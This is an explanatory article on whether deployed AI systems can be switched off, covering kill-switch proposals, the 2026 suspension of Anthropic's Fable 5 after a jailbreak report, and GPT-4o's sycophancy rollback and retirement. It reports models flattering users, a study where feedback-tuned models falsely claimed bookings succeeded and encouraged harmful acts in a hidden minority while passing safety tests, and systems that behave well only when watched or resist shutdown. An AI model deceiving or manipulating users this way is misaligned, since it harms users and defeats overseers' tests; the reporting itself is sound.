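# Turning off a deployed AI system: whether it can be done, and the case for keeping it running

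## What it means to turn off an AI system

Turning off an AI system means stopping a trained model from running, or cutting it off from the people and machines it acts on. The phrase can refer to a user closing a chat window, a company withdrawing a model from millions of customers, or a technician pulling the power cable out of a rack of computers. Each of these leaves something else running. Policymakers in the United States have proposed requiring "AI kill switches", which are mechanisms prepared in advance to stop or restrict a system quickly, and a bill to require them was before Congress in 2026. The companies that run these systems have reasons to keep them on, including revenue and usage records that help them build the next version.

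### From training to a running model

A language model is physically a very large file of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each part of the model's network affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes how developers arrive at these weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run huge amounts of text, images or audio through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then tune the model with shorter rounds of training that adjust its behaviour, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer. When tuning ends, the weights stop changing, and the developer has a file that anyone with access can copy like any other.

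The model file does nothing until someone loads it onto chips and gives it input. So stopping a model ends a computation but leaves the file where it was.

Most people use a hosted model, whose weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Some developers instead publish their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Companies build products around models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a browser or a payment service. Software carries out each action the model selects and returns the result to it, so the agent can work through many steps with little supervision.

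### One request, and the places to stop it

Suppose someone asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to plan a trip. The message travels over the internet to Anthropic's own service or, if an employer buys Claude through a cloud company, to Amazon's or Google's. Software there checks the account and passes the message to one of several pools of servers. The model is too large for a single chip, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains, so engineers split it across tens of chips or more. Those chips calculate a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each next fragment of text), pick one, and repeat until the answer is complete. Filters may check the text before it goes back to the phone. The phone did almost none of the work, and turning it off does not stop the model, a point the campaigners behind If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies make in *Can we just pull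 the plug?*

An agent works through repeated requests to a model in a data centre. The model responds with an instruction, such as to search for flights. A program on the user's computer or the employer's server carries it out and sends the result to the data centre for the next step. The agent therefore runs in at least two places, which may belong to different companies.

Anthropic's postmortem on faults in its service gives some idea of how spread out a hosted model is. In August 2025 a fault began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. In the worst hour it affected 16% of requests for that model. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, and the rollout was complete on its own platform and Google's by 16 September and on Amazon's by 18 September. This wasn't an emergency stop, and an order to cut access could presumably be carried out much faster, but anyone who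 wanted to stop Claude everywhere would have had to reach three companies' platforms.

The smallest thing to stop is one session, which the user or the operator can end while every other conversation continues. The next step up is to revoke an agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys it uses to reach email, files or bank accounts. This leaves the model running but removes its means of acting. SC Media UK reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials. A business that does this can cut off one agent without locking out its staff. The provider of the model can also close a customer's whole account. As Goryachev writes on his personal blog, a business that built its agent on somebody else's model has authority only over its own integration, not over the model itself.

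The developer can go further and withdraw one version of a model and send its requests to another, or withdraw the model from everyone. Withdrawal from everyone happened in June 2026, when a US government order led to what *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes as a de facto global shutdown of Anthropic's two newest models.

AI software runs on chips in data centres connected by cables. A data centre's operator can disconnect one chip or cut power to the whole site, and network companies can block a single address or sever many links. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI research at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a stricter design to the journalist Peter Hall, in which each chip would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop working if none came (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Scientific American,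 September 2026). *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists chip kill switches among possible controls on data centres, along with limits on the connections between chips. These are proposals, and a chip kill switch could also stop other customers' work running on the same chip.

In November 2026, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, published *AI Kill Switches*. The paper sorts shutdown options by "intervention level", from hardware and physical infrastructure to software and communications. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the organisations with the technical control to carry out a shutdown order. An owner need not be the system's developer. Actions at every level can be narrow or broad, targeting one network address or many, for example, or one chip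 or a whole data centre. Broad actions disrupt more bystanders, so the choice ought to depend on the incident. Blocking an address or restricting access may be enough against a criminal misusing a commercial model. An agent that has escaped its container without its operator's knowledge may call for several broad measures at once and coordination among several owners.

On this account, an official needs to know several things before giving an order, including where the incident originates, the least disruptive measure that would stop it, who is responsible for that measure and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. This is ordinary information, but it is a lot to find out during an emergency.

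Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with the shutdown systems that are standard in refineries and chemical plants. Nitzberg is less comfortable with the comparison. He told Hall that a factory has one big switch, while for AI the idea is "more of an aspiration than a reality". Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cut-off is probably "technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable, but that doing the same on a global scale is almost impossible. The industrial comparison and Nitzberg's objection are more compatible than they seem, because Vermeer's easy case depends on a company that controls the servers and defenders who know which ones to cut off.

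### Kinds of shutdown, and what none of them undoes

A suspension is a shutdown that the operator means to reverse. The weights stay in storage, and the model can return as soon as they are loaded. A rollback replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one, so the service continues and loses only the newest changes. Engineers also roll back other software. In the 2025 incident, Anthropic rolled back changes to the programs that serve Claude and did not change the weights. Retirement is a planned, lasting end to a model's availability in a product, though a company that keeps the weights can bring the model back.

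Deleting the weights is the only one of these acts that the operator cannot reverse, and it works only if the operator holds every copy. Once a developer has published the weights, deleting its own file does not affect the copies other people hold.

Even a complete and immediate shutdown does not undo what an AI system has already done. Gulf News, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, gave the example of an agent that handles a company's payments. If an employee stops the agent a minute after it sends the bank a payment instruction, the bank's system will still process the instruction. Someone has to find out whether the payment is pending or complete, and whether the bank can still cancel it. Similarly, stopping an agent that changes customer records prevents further changes but does not correct earlier ones.

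Connected services may also still be working through instructions they received earlier, even when a dashboard shows no activity. According to the same article, the NCSC warned in August 2026 that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, and that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models. If staff restart the agent before checking unfinished transactions, the original fault may resume. Staff planning a shutdown therefore need a list of every system the agent can reach, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

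### Running and learning

Most deployed models do not learn from their conversations, though many users assume they do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. After the freeze, a model's weights stay the same even over a million conversations. Telling the model that it did well does not change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. When a chatbot recalls a user's name from last month, the product has looked the name up in a separate store and added it to the model's input.

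An AI system improves from use indirectly. The operator stores interaction data, such as conversations, ratings, and suggestions that users accepted or rejected. The developer may later train a new version on some of this data, then test and release that version. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives the interval between such updates as weeks to months.

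A suspended model with fixed weights is unchanged when it is restarted. While it is off, the operator loses the revenue and interaction data the model would have generated. The argument that a system improves by staying in use therefore depends on what its developer does with that data.

Researchers are working on models that would break this pattern. Nvidia has published a technique called TTT-E2E, in which a model updates some of its weights while reading a long text; S&P Global contrasts this with the frozen weights of most deployments. Google's Titans design keeps the main model fixed during use but attaches a small memory module that changes. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) counts a system as learning after deployment only if what it takes in during use affects its later behaviour.

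A model that keeps learning after deployment would be harder to manage with the tools described so far. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, that updates its weights whenever programmers accept or reject its suggestions. Some programmers object when CodeBot refuses a request, many with legitimate reasons. Over thousands of exchanges the updates make refusals rarer, though nobody has attacked the system or decided on the change. After six months the safety tests no longer describe the model in use. The operator could roll back only to a saved snapshot, and would lose everything useful the model had learned since. The operator also could not delete only the bad lesson, because no reliable method exists for removing one pattern from the weights. In January 2026 the Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not yet arrived for the most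 advanced models.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asked Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. He answered in *Can't we just unplug it?* by listing six properties that make any system, artificial or not, hard to stop.

Rapidity and imperceptibility both affect whether people notice a problem in time. Rapidity means that a system gains power faster than people can respond, as a flash flood does. The standard AI example is a hypothetical system that speeds up its own improvement. Imperceptibility means that people don't see the power or the harm until late, for instance because a model behaves well only when it is watched. Each makes the other worse, and early detection can make up for slow reactions.

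Robustness comes from ordinary good engineering. Companies build online services with spare machines so that the services survive the loss of a server or a power supply, but this also makes them harder to turn off on purpose. Sourbut admits that he does not know how to mitigate this. Dependence creates a problem like that of a bank that is too big to fail. If a hospital relied on a model to schedule its operations, switching the model off would harm patients, and the people harmed would have reason to oppose the shutdown.

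Defence covers anything a system, or people acting for it, can use to resist an attempt to stop it, such as weapons, cyberattacks, propaganda and legal protection. Expansionism covers growth and copying, as seen in computer viruses and invasive species. Model weights are as easy to copy as any other file, so people may spread a dangerous model long before any model could spread itself.

Sourbut thought that enough of any one of the six could make a system hard to turn off. He expected dependence to cause the first practical problems, and thought users' emotional attachment might matter as much as money. He also separated the mechanics of unplugging a system from whether it has an incentive to avoid shutdown. This distinction is useful because spare servers, dependent customers and published weights all make a system harder to stop, even if it has no goals.

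One question about any particular system is whether anyone controls enough of the machines to stop every copy that matters. Another is whether the system would interfere with an attempt to stop it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them.

The third is whether anyone would use it. Vermeer told Hall that even where a kill switch is trivial to build, there are incentives not to use it, because a shutdown disrupts operations and puts the operator at a competitive disadvantage. The NCSC wants organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Many have apparently not done so. The question Goryachev hears most often is who may turn off an agent that goes wrong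 at eleven on a Saturday night, and how long that would take.

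## Claude Fable 5: a deployed model disabled worldwide in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide, three days after releasing them. The US government had ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using them. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

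Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations look for weaknesses in important software before attackers do. Fable 5, the version for everyone else, ran behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block anything resembling help with a cyberattack. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers strict enough to block many harmless requests too, so only requests that looked very clearly safe got through.

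### From Amazon's report to the order

Within two days of the release, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to Claude through its cloud business. According to Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction in *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and then Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, which he did the same day. At least five other companies called officials that night and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

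The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026), and it threatened criminal and civil penalties.

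### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Nolan also cites a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's technique. The basis for that suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

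David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, blamed Anthropic. He wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused" (quoted in New Kerala, 2026). Sacks described the export control as a reluctant response to the refusal. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* adds that he wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

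Anthropic replied that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. The company said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

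On 30 June Anthropic disclosed that Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Its first statement had not mentioned this. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, Chinese military intelligence could have obtained this particular ability without Fable 5. Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the sort of questions that ordinary defenders ask.

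Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they cover one technique on one set of flaws. Officials could reasonably have worried about the next bypass, since Anthropic had put Fable 5 behind classifiers because the underlying model could do things that Haiku 4.5 could not. But Anthropic also thinks that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks. If so, the company argued, a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop new releases by every leading developer.

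Sacks's charge of refusal is harder for Anthropic to answer. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites reporting that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. Anthropic eventually produced a fix, but it took days or weeks, so withdrawal was presumably the only option on Friday afternoon. The company could turn the model off but declined to do so until the government threatened it with penalties. It may have been right about the jailbreak, but an operator that is confident in its product and losing money by the hour will often believe it is right.

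### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped the model for everyone

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export (a "deemed export") even when that person is in the United States. The order therefore applied to a Canadian working in New York and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a customer is, but not her nationality. Many requests also come from software rather than directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that the restriction could extend to internal tools and autonomous agents that passed prompts to the models, if foreign staff could use those tools. To block only the people the order covered, Anthropic would have needed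 to know who used each customer's software as well as who held each account. The order took effect immediately, so the company cut off everyone.

Two weeks later, the government made a narrower restriction possible by letting Anthropic check customers against a list of approved organisations instead of asking anyone's nationality. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 again and exempted their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's.

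It isn't clear that the Commerce Department had the power to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department's export bureau did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought existing law did not cover it. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals with emergency shutdown directly. Anthropic disputed the decision but complied.

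### How long the shutdown took

Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension at 8:50 pm Eastern, about three and a half hours after the letter arrived. The time comes from a copy kept by the outage-monitoring service IsDown, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26 pm, Amazon's cloud business told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Axios reports that the public lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 pm.

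Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products also had to act. GitHub (2026) suspended the model the same day throughout Copilot, its coding assistant. Notion, which makes office software, announced at 11:04 pm that it had disabled Fable 5, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026). These times show when each company told its customers, and access may have ended slightly earlier or later.

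The shutdown took between four and five hours from the order, or about nine hours from the 1 pm call, and much of the nine hours was spent on argument. By comparison, Anthropic's 2025 repair took two weeks to reach every cloud platform.

Conditions were also close to ideal for a fast shutdown. Anthropic controlled access, either directly or through business partners that complied with its requests. It knew exactly which models to stop, and it had not published their weights. No account of the evening reports that either model interfered, and a hosted model answering requests has no obvious way to control which requests reach it. The speed of this shutdown is therefore poor evidence of how quickly anyone could stop an agent that was trying to keep running, and it has no bearing on a model whose weights are already public.

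### What customers lost, and what they used instead

Anthropic kept its other models running, including Opus 4.8, its best widely available model before Fable 5. It also kept the weights of the suspended models, since the order restricted access but did not require Anthropic to delete anything.

Some customers could easily switch to another model. Notion's users lost Fable 5 in their personal agents, but the custom agents they had set to run on it switched to Opus 4.8. Copilot users could choose among several other Claude models. Regulated businesses had more to do, because a bank that has tested one model for a task, for example, can't assume that another will do it the same way. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their promises to customers, their rules on data and their validation procedures before sending work to a replacement.

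Customers who moved to Opus 4.8 also remained dependent on Anthropic. On 23 June, while Fable 5 was still off, multiple Claude models had elevated errors (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic identified a fix within minutes, but customers who wanted protection from problems at Anthropic needed a model from another company.

Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes litigation software and employs its developers in Canada, made the strongest claim of dependence. It sued the government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) quotes the complaint, which called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform". Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed the directive was sidelining its engineers and making it lose competitive ground that it could never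 regain.

There are reasons to be sceptical of the harm Legion described. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, which left little time for a platform to come to depend on it, and a company asking a court for urgent relief has an incentive to describe the harm in strong terms. Legion's competitors also lost the model that night. The complaint is better evidence of how quickly a small company can reorganise its work around the newest model than of lasting damage from losing it.

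The loss to people defending computer systems may have been more serious. Glasswing partners had been using an earlier version, Mythos Preview, since April. By late May they had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software in a single month, according to Anthropic figures reported by InfoQ (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) said the removal had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. Nobody has published how many flaws went unfound during the suspension, but if Mythos 5 was speeding up this work, switching it off for safety also created a security risk by delaying their discovery.

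Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals and companies in the UK had been using Fable 5, and Nolan reports that the episode revived calls in Europe for AI that no foreign government could withdraw. American senators raised a related concern in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026), warning that customers may avoid building US models into critical work if the government can suspend them without notice. The senators think this would help Chinese competitors, and it may. But the next shutdown would also be less disruptive for customers who expect suspensions and keep a tested alternative ready, so an operator or an official would have less reason to delay it.

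### Improving the safeguards while the model was off

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on Amazon's cloud the same day. The restored model had a new classifier, which Anthropic trained during the suspension to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8.

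Anthropic says that the new classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop attacks that nobody has reported. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic expects to reduce later.

Anthropic improved a safeguard on Fable 5 while the public could not use the model, which bears on the common argument that AI systems improve by staying in use. The company reported a change to the classifier and none to the weights, so the model itself became no more capable. Some steps in the work needed public use more than others.

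Finding the jailbreak required access to Fable 5, but not millions of users. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Amazon's researchers found their technique soon after the release, so having more people trying probably helped. But the researchers were professionals doing deliberate tests, and Anthropic could have given them access under a restricted programme.

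Training the classifier required examples of what to block. Amazon's report supplied some, and Anthropic worked on the problem with Amazon and the government. Anthropic may also have trained the classifier on customer records, but it has not said whether it did. It keeps Fable 5's inputs and outputs for 30 days to study jailbreaks, so a conversation from launch day would have been stored until 9 July. If Anthropic did use these records, the three days of public use helped, but another nineteen days of use were evidently not necessary.

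Engineers can measure the 99% figure privately by running the known technique many times. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic announced the extra false alarms the day before public access resumed, so it already knew about them. It could have found them with stored or invented requests, or with traffic to its other models, which were still running.

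The strongest argument for public use is that it helps reduce false alarms. Within days of the model's return, users were complaining about blocked questions in basic biology and tighter limits on coding, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Complaints like these identify harmless requests that no tester thought to try. Anthropic could pay testers to look for them, but a few hundred people would probably miss many of the unusual but legitimate requests that a very large public makes. While the model was suspended, Anthropic could make it safer against a known attack, but reducing false alarms was harder without users.

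Anthropic gives another reason for wanting records of use. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said at the launch that keeping data for a limited time lets Anthropic detect patterns of misuse that no single exchange would reveal. Detecting misuse is a good reason to monitor a model while it runs, but it does little to justify keeping the model running, because a model that is switched off cannot be misused.

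Anthropic also lost some business by keeping the records. InfoQ reports that Microsoft removed Fable 5 from the models its own staff could choose in Copilot because the 30-day rule conflicted with Microsoft's policy of retaining nothing. By September the rule had loosened for some customers. GitHub (2026) announced that approved enterprises could send requests to Fable 5 through a service that retains no data. These enterprises will later have to move to a system with automated safety monitoring, in which eligible customers can hold the stored data and the encryption keys themselves.

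## GPT-4o: tuned on user approval, withdrawn, brought back and withdrawn again

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, or a version of it, three times without any government ordering it to. In April 2025 it rolled back a faulty update within days of releasing it. In August 2025 it removed the whole model from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers after they complained. In February 2026 it retired the model from ChatGPT again and did not reverse the decision. OpenAI controlled the servers, so it could always turn the model off, but its users had a lot of influence over whether it did.

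GPT-4o was popular and helped OpenAI make money. According to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from its release on 13 May 2024, longer than any other model except the original. Wu also cites estimates that ChatGPT's mobile app revenue rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o and reached a then-record $20.3 million that month.

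### How ratings made the model flatter its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tunes its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that highly rated answers become more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Engineers decide how much each signal counts.

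For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also press thumbs-up because an answer pleased them. Suppose someone shows ChatGPT a plan for a café that would run out of money in three months. One answer points this out, and another calls the plan inspired. If more people press thumbs-up for the praise than for the warning, training makes praise more likely for everyone, including people with much worse plans.

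The updated model became sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the update weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not blame the ratings alone, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had described the mistake simply as too much focus on short-term feedback.

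Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the test results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

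The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn good ratings. A model that flattered people would likely do well on that measure whether or not its answers had improved.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it reduced the flattery without changing the weights, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT's software adds to each conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

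Withdrawing this version was close to the easiest shutdown decision an operator can face, because OpenAI still had the older one and users who went back to it lost almost nothing they had been relying on a week earlier.

Users' ratings had helped to cause the problem, and public use revealed it within three days. OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps it notice subtle faults that its tests miss. But it also proposed an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models before release. If a few thousand volunteers would have noticed the flattery, OpenAI did not need to expose hundreds of millions of people to it to discover it.

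Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, was more pessimistic about the ratings. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he called any use of thumbs-up data risky because he did not think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

An experiment from the previous year gives some support to that worry. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained. They had it talk to users simulated by language models, which gave its answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They tuned the model on those ratings, then repeated the process with the tuned version. They used about 128,000 different starting prompts across four kinds of conversation.

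In one set of conversations, the simulated user wanted to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating when the model mentioned it. After a few rounds of tuning, the model began claiming the booking had succeeded. In another set, modelled on therapy, users wanted to do something harmful, such as go back to using drugs. They rewarded the model for encouraging them, and it soon began to do so.

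Williams and colleagues also tried a more realistic version in which only 2% of the therapy users rewarded bad advice. The model could distinguish the two groups by the background it received on each user. It encouraged the harmful behaviour of the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

Filtering the training data helped in some cases. When another model removed harmful conversations before each round of tuning, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming success but began talking users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety training data, even up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests.

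These results come from simulated users and from 2024 models that are small by current standards (the largest had 27 billion weights). Williams and colleagues also tuned on ratings alone, while OpenAI combined ratings with other signals. The experiment therefore can't show how often a commercial model would manipulate real people, but it does show that an average over all users can hide manipulation. OpenAI noticed its April mistake quickly because the model flattered so many people. A model that mistreated only 2% of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week would mistreat 10 million people, and its average rating might still go up.

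### Removed and restored in August 2025

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It presented the change as an ordinary improvement. Wu reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that thousands of people protested within hours. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within about a day, Altman agreed to let paying subscribers choose GPT-4o again, and it soon returned as a "legacy" option.

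OpenAI (2026) later said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as coming up with creative ideas, and because they preferred the model's warmth and conversational style. Free users had lost the same model, but OpenAI restored it only for paying subscribers, who could cancel. Cancellations must have been a consideration, but this does not prove that OpenAI was afraid of them, because serving the model to fewer people is also cheaper.

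The August episode doesn't show that complaints would have reversed an emergency shutdown, because OpenAI was not withdrawing GPT-4o as dangerous. However, Wu notes that OpenAI had listed among GPT-5's improvements a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. OpenAI therefore restored a model that it considered worse in this respect, and some users wanted it back because of the attachment that worried OpenAI.

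In September OpenAI found a partial workaround. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch to another model during a conversation about sensitive or emotional topics, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. This kept GPT-4o available but stopped it from handling some of the conversations that most concerned OpenAI. It also gave users a new complaint, since they could no longer be sure which model was answering.

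### The case for keeping GPT-4o

People who campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o had several reasons. Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13% described dependence on the model for work, and about 27% expressed a personal attachment to it. Some posts did both, and more than half fitted none of Lai's categories. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of what committed campaigners thought than of how many users agreed.

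The argument for keeping GPT-4o that outsiders can most easily appreciate is that people relied on it for work. They had spent months learning how it responded and had built routines around it. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its removal without notice "a huge blow". A newer model may score higher on every test and still be worse for someone whose prompts and habits suit the old one. Wu, who studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, concludes that a technical successor does not necessarily replace a model for its users.

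Others had lost something more like a friend. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked to be allowed to choose the earlier model again. OpenAI caused these users real distress by turning the model off, even if they were mistaken about what GPT-4o was.

Campaigners also objected to how OpenAI made the decision. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Many had paid for a service that let them choose among models, and OpenAI removed that choice without asking them. Lai argues that this loss helped turn private grievances into a collective protest about rights, although the evidence shows only that the two kinds of complaint tended to occur together.

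Others saw the campaign itself as a warning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's argument that a model tuned to respond well to emotions can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, and that their attachment is therefore a safety problem. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon.

Sourbut's warning about emotional dependence does not require GPT-4o to have wanted anything. If OpenAI tunes a model on approval, the model will tend to behave in ways that people like, and people who like it will defend it. But people would also defend a model that was good for them. A strong protest shows that users want to keep a model, but it is very weak evidence of whether they are better off with it, so an operator needs other evidence, such as what happens to heavy users over time.

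### Retirement in February 2026

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. After the first removal, Altman had promised "plenty of notice" of any future one, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). It is unclear whether 15 days met that promise. In May 2026, OpenAI gave users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3, according to its *Model release notes*.

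OpenAI said it had built what users liked about GPT-4o into its newer models, with better support for creative work and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Some press reports turned this percentage into 800,000 people, an estimate based on ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's percentage was for a single day, when fewer people use ChatGPT than in a whole week, so the daily number of GPT-4o users was probably lower than 800,000. More people than that daily number may have used GPT-4o at least once a week, because not everyone who liked it used it every day.

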